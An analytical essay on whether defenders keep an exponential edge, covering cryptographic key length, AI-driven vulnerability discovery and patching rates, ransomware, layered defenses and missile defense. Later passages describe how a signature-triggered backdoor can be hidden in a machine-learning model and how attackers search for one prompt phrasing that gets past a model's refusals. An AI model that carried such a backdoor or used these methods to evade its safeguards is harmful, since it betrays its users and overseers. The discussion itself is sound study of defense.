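The exponential gap stops growing once bypassing the cipher takes less work than guessing the key. Suppose the easiest bypass takes as much work as 2^60 guesses. The attacker will guess keys of up to 60 bits and use the bypass for longer ones, so the work of an attack stops rising at 2^60. Beyond 60 bits, a longer key adds to the defender's work without adding protection, and ratio-for-success becomes k / 2^60, which rises slowly with k, instead of k / 2^k.

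Mistakes in cryptographic software are common enough to matter. Claude Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that programs use to encrypt data, before it attacked the algorithms. Anthropic traced these vulnerabilities to errors in how programmers had implemented the algorithms. The best-known older case is Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the OpenSSL library. Attackers could trick an affected server into returning pieces of its memory, sometimes including its private key, and a longer key did not make the attack harder.

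A design can also fail without any coding error. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to find failures in eight published constructions. In one lattice-based voting protocol, a voter under pressure could no longer hide how they had voted. Each failure was "one level above the assumption it rests on", so the attackers did not need to solve the underlying hard mathematical problem.

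Strong encryption still limits what an attacker can do. Someone who taps a cable can copy the traffic of millions of people at once, but if the traffic is well encrypted, they must get into a device, a server or a piece of software to read it. Encryption helps by leaving fewer places to attack, but key length has little bearing on how well defenders can protect those places.

### Changing keys in time

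When a better attack appears, users can switch to longer keys or another algorithm for new messages, but this doesn't protect messages that an eavesdropper has copied. The NSA (2026) warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can.

The key length of a recorded message is fixed, but defenders can easily prepare for steady improvements in attackers' hardware. If attackers' computing power doubles every two years, each extra bit of key keeps a message secret for two more years, so 20 extra bits add 40 years with little extra work for the defender. A new method of attack is harder to plan for because it can reduce the key's effective length by many bits at once.

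The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years it takes to switch systems, and z the number of years until an attacker can break the old ones. If x + y is greater than z, some data will lose its protection too early. For example, if data must stay secret for ten years, switching takes ten years, and attackers can break the old system after 15, then data sent under the old system after year five will be exposed too soon.

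Replacing the systems that manage public keys can take a decade or more, according to The Quantum Insider's *U.S. Federal Agencies Are Stepping Up for the Quantum Security Transition* (2026). A June 2026 order sets deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for certain uses in federal agencies' high-value systems, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). After the December discoveries, Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own target from several years away to the first half of 2027.

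Moving quickly has its own risk. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, found the NSA's advice surprising because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. Hybrid encryption answers this objection well by combining an older method with a post-quantum one, so an attacker has to break both to read a message. Current versions of the main browsers do this by default when the website also supports it, pairing an elliptic curve with ML-KEM.

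Signatures are less urgent in one respect, because forging an old signature years later is usually of little use. Firmware signatures are an exception. The NSA notes that the algorithms a device uses to check its firmware may be impossible to update after purchase, so a forger who breaks them could attack the device for as long as it is in use.

CIRG and Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, both recommend systems that can switch algorithms easily, along with alternatives based on different mathematics. NIST has already chosen one such alternative, HQC, as a backup. These preparations make the next switch faster, but they can't protect messages that someone has already recorded.

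### When the attacker holds the key

The exponential gap favors whoever holds the key, which can be the attacker. Ransomware is the most familiar example. The program encrypts a victim's files with a new symmetric key, encrypts that key with the attacker's public key, and deletes the unencrypted key. Adam Young and Moti Yung described this kind of attack in 1996. A victim who analyzes the program finds only the public key. The encryption takes little computation, but the victim would need about 2^128 operations to undo it without the private key.

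Ransomware victims get their files back the way attackers get around encryption, by avoiding the cipher. A backup makes the key unnecessary, although it doesn't stop a criminal from publishing stolen files. Software mistakes can also help. During the 2017 WannaCry outbreak, the researcher Adrien Guinet found that some infected Windows XP computers still had in memory the primes used to generate the private key. Victims who had not restarted their machines could sometimes use those primes to recover their files.

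A similar gap can protect a hidden backdoor in a machine-learning model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) consider a company that trains a model for a client, such as a bank screening loan applications. The company secretly makes the model change its decision if small details of an application form a valid digital signature of the rest. Anyone with the signing key can then get an application approved by changing it slightly.

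The bank can test the model on as many applications as it likes, but it would have to forge a signature to find even one on which the backdoor matters. Seeing some altered applications doesn't help it produce others, so more testing is as futile as trying to guess a long key.

The bank might still notice the check by examining the model's internals. For one narrow class of models, the paper describes a second backdoor that stays hidden even from someone who can see the whole model and its training data. This result assumes that a problem related to LWE is hard, so here a better attack on lattices would help the defender.

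A defender may also be able to remove a backdoor without finding it, as Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2024 for some simple tasks. If the correct answer is a linear function of the input, the defender can add random numbers to the input, run the model, and subtract the model's answer for the random numbers alone. The result is still correct, but the model never receives the original input, so the details the attacker put in it no longer trigger the backdoor.

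## Whether software, AI systems and physical conflict share the gap

Outside cryptography, few protections have a work factor that anyone can calculate. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for secure systems, then lists work factor as one of two ideas from physical security that apply only imperfectly to computers. The idea works well enough for passwords. There are 26^4, or 456,976, passwords of four lowercase letters. Trying them all would take a person at a terminal a long time, but a computer that tests a million a second would need about half a second.

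Many computer protections, however, cannot be defeated by guessing. In one of Saltzer and Schroeder's examples, the hardware checks every memory address a program uses against the program's permitted range and refuses any address outside it, no matter how many the program tries. An attacker has to wait for a hardware failure or look for a mistake in the implementation, and it is very hard to estimate how long either will take. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that concentrating on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat can create false confidence in the system as a whole.

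### Finding and fixing software flaws

Looking for implementation mistakes takes much less effort with AI, and there is a good argument that this will eventually favor defenders. There is so much software, and there are so few skilled reviewers, that attackers and defenders have so far been at the low-effort end of the zero-day model, where they mostly find different flaws. AI models can read whole programs. Once defenders use them to find nearly every flaw, preferably before release, attackers will have few left to exploit.

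Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's zero-day model, if attacker and defender find flaws independently, the attacker can expect 16 zero days for every 100 flaws when each side finds 20% of them, 25 at 50%, and about 13 at 85%. If both sides' tools worked as well on real software as on CyberGym, the most dangerous period would already be over, but real software may be harder to search.

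The zero-day model assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find, but in 2026 they are far from doing so. In April Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws. By November 2 Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings and listed 7,349 of them in a public ledger. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that, after a researcher removed duplicates and withdrawn entries, Anthropic had marked 217 flaws as fixed and had reported 4,866 more to the software's maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that between September 8 and November 2 the total number of findings grew by 11,813, while the number marked as fixed grew by 15.

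The figure of 217 is too low. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German-language article, points out that Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 findings that maintainers have published fixes for, about 12% of the 5,087 it has reported. These figures also leave out repairs that companies make to their own products. VulnCheck also sells vulnerability data. Large software makers seem to be keeping up better. Anthropic says that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times the usual number of patches, and *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April.

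Extending the zero-day model slightly shows how much the repair rate matters. Suppose each side independently finds a share x of all flaws, and defenders fix a share r of the ones they find. The attacker can then use a share x(1 − rx) of all flaws. The table gives the number of flaws the attacker can use out of every 100.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Defenders fix all they find | Defenders fix half | Defenders fix 12% |
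|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| 50% | 25 | 38 | 47 |
| 85% | 13 | 49 | 76 |
| 100% | 0 | 50 | 88 |

If defenders fix half or less of what they find, more searching by both sides never starts to favor defense. The 12% figure comes from a young program and should rise as maintainers work through recent reports. But it has to rise above 50% before better discovery could favor defense, as the hopeful argument requires.

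Pesoli and colleagues argue that AI is moving the bottleneck from finding flaws to checking reports, writing patches and releasing them. Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of its 29,000 candidate flaws by October and said it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity". Some maintainers asked the company to slow its disclosures, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. Of 34 reports that the maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had examined by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor ones and nine were still awaiting a verdict. If each check took two hours, the maintainer would have spent more than eight hours checking for every confirmed flaw. Checking work grows in proportion to the number of reports, whereas a cipher's user can offset a thousandfold increase in guessing by adding ten bits to the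 key.

Slow repair also means defenders benefit less when both sides find the same flaws. If a fix takes months, an attacker who rediscovers the flaw can use it in the meantime. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched when Anthropic reported them, so other people are finding some of the same flaws.

In response, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the wait before publishing a flaw's details from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the 30-day limit takes effect in 2027 and that Anthropic chose it because AI makes rediscovery more likely. The shorter deadline gives attackers less time to exploit a secret flaw, but also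 gives overworked maintainers less time to fix it.

Lohn and Jackson modeled some of these questions in 2022 for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. In their model, testers find flaws quickly at first and then more slowly. Tools that only speed up testing help defenders, who can use up the supply of flaws sooner, perhaps before release. Tools that make testing more creative may do more harm than good, because they keep turning up new flaws for both sides. Lohn and Jackson saw little to gain from writing patches faster, since about 80% of flaws already had a patch on the day of disclosure. But installing patches five times as fast would cut the peak number of exposed flaws by about 25%. Their advice about installation still holds, but the open-source reports of 2026 have added an earlier delay, before any patch exists.

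Many organizations are slow to install available patches. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a UK government finding that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. It argues that such firms have spent little on security because few attackers bothered with them, and that AI will change this by making each additional attack cheaper. Garfinkel and Dafoe's defensive phase requires defenders to increase their investment too. A firm that doesn't is like someone who keeps the same short key while attackers buy faster computers.

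### Layers of defense

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders, and finds no single answer to which side AI will help. One argument is that attackers need only one success, and another is that they must get past every defense. Both can be true because they describe different arrangements. An attacker can often choose among many flaws and use whichever works, but defenses can also be layered so that the attacker has to beat them all.

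In Lohn's 2026 model of layered defenses, a few more layers can offset an exponential increase in independent attacks, much as a few more key bits can. If each layer stops 90% of the attempts that reach it, three layers let through one attempt in 1,000 and six let through one in a million, so an attacker facing six layers needs 1,000 times as many attempts as one facing three.

The calculation multiplies the layers' failure rates, which is valid only if the layers fail independently. Lohn discusses whether attacks are independent but does not state the assumption that the layers are. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 exploits a weakness that all six layers share, such as a stolen administrator password. About one attempt in 10,000 then gets through, a hundred times as many as the formula predicts, and a seventh layer makes almost no difference.

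The exponential gain also disappears if the attacker learns and each beaten layer stays broken. The attacker then gets through three of these 90% layers after 27 failed attempts on average, and six after 54.

A defender can recover the exponential gain by detecting the attempts. Lohn assumes the defender then removes the attacker and repairs every broken layer. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being detected, Lohn's formula gives the attacker about a 25% chance of getting through three layers unnoticed, 6% for six layers and 0.4% for twelve.

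The relative speed of attacker and defender matters a great deal. In another version of the model, the chance that a single attack succeeds is e^(−λτn), where λ is the rate at which the defender detects intruders, τ is the time an attacker needs to beat a layer, and n is the number of layers. With ten layers and λτ equal to 1, about one attack in 22,000 succeeds. If the attacker becomes twice as fast and the defender does not, about one in 148 succeeds, and the defender needs 20 layers to restore the original odds. If AI speeds up both sides equally, each attack is as likely to succeed as before, but attackers can make more of them.

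Lohn notes that each added layer may slow down work, annoy users or add expense, so a company can't add layers as freely as a cipher's designer can lengthen a key.

### Proofs about programs

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a particular property. Such proofs have usually required years of expert work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Some people expect AI to extend verification to all software, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* accepts that this may happen for some well-equipped companies.

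Suppose a proof shows that a program, when run as a single thread, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. An attacker could search within those limits forever without finding such a crash, just as Saltzer and Schroeder's program can try every forbidden address without gaining access.

The proof rules out one class of attack completely, whereas guessing a longer key is still possible but takes more computation. In the zero-day model, the proof would remove some, but not all, of the flaws from the total, N. An attacker can still look for errors that appear only with larger inputs or several threads, or for mistakes unrelated to memory, such as a rule that gives the wrong person access to a file. The guarantee also depends on the property being stated correctly and the hardware behaving as expected.

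Making proofs easier to produce could still help defenders a lot, because it would make it more feasible to rule out any precisely defined kind of flaw throughout a program before its release. But each new program needs its own proof, and a change to the code may require another.

### AI models

The blog post *Exponentially harder isn't hard enough yet* suggests that exponential gaps may exist well beyond cryptography, such as in choosing good representatives in an election or avoiding overpaying for advertised goods. People may already have an exponential advantage over those who try to mislead them, but not yet be intelligent enough for it to protect them, just as a good cipher doesn't protect someone who uses a 20-bit key that any laptop can find. The post gives no derivation for this possibility. A cipher's designer knows how much protection one more bit of key adds, but it is unclear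 what the equivalent would be for a voter or an AI model.

A contrary argument is that the gap works against companies that provide AI models. Such a company has to prepare its model to refuse harmful requests however people phrase them, while an attacker works on the finished model and needs to find only one phrasing that succeeds. There is also no key to distinguish attackers from ordinary customers, because both use the model in the same way.

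Under certain assumptions, the attacker's advantage could be exponential. A company that tests its model on random requests needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that fewer than one request in 1,000 produces a harmful answer. For one in a million, it needs about three million. Suppose each tenfold reduction in the failure rate adds one day to a skilled attacker's search. Going from one in 1,000 to one in a million would then require 1,000 times as many tests and add three days to the attacker's search.

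The argument depends heavily on that second assumption. It is plausible for an attacker who learns from each refusal, but one who tried requests at random would need 1,000 times as many attempts. Besides testing at random, companies can add separate filters, watch for repeated attempts and close accounts, which gives them some of the benefits of layers and detection in Lohn's model. They lose the benefit of detection when an attacker runs a downloaded copy of a model, because they can't see the failed attempts.

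### Missiles and drones

Missile defense has an exponential in its formula, but the defender still does worse as both sides grow. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that uses interceptors to shoot down incoming missiles. They take their model from a textbook by Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress. The attacker fires A missiles, and the defender divides D interceptors evenly among them. Each interceptor destroys its target with probability P, and each missile that survives hits the ship with probability Q. The expected number of hits is

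Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Let Q be 1 and P be 0.5. With two interceptors per missile, a quarter of the missiles get through, so ten missiles produce 2.5 hits on average and 100 produce 25. When both sides grow in proportion, hits grow at the same rate, which is offensive scaling.

The exponent does help the defender if the number of missiles stays fixed. Against ten missiles, raising the number of interceptors from 20 to 60 cuts the expected hits from 2.5 to about 0.16. But the attacker can cancel those 40 extra interceptors by firing ten more missiles, because the defender then has only three interceptors per missile and the expected hits return to 2.5.

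The defender also needs more interceptors per missile as the attack grows. To keep the expected number of hits at one, the ship needs three interceptors for each of eight missiles, six for each of 64, and ten for each of 1,024. An added interceptor works against only one missile, whereas an added bit in a cipher's key makes every guess less likely to succeed, because each guess has to match the whole key.

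Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that the defender could escape this pattern by launching enough interceptors to block every path to the ship. They argue that the interceptors would get in each other's way and might destroy one another, and that a ship can carry only so many. They conclude that missile defense probably shows purely offensive scaling in the number of missiles.

They were more hopeful about using drones to defend against drone swarms. Defending drones may be able to coordinate closely, hover in one area and attack several attackers in turn, so a large enough defending swarm might cover all the airspace around a target. Growing swarms would then help attackers first and defenders later. The two authors called this plausible but far from certain, and noted that it matters less if defenders rely mainly on guns or other weapons. They left pathogen attacks, phishing, blockades, aerial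 bombing and terrorism to future work.
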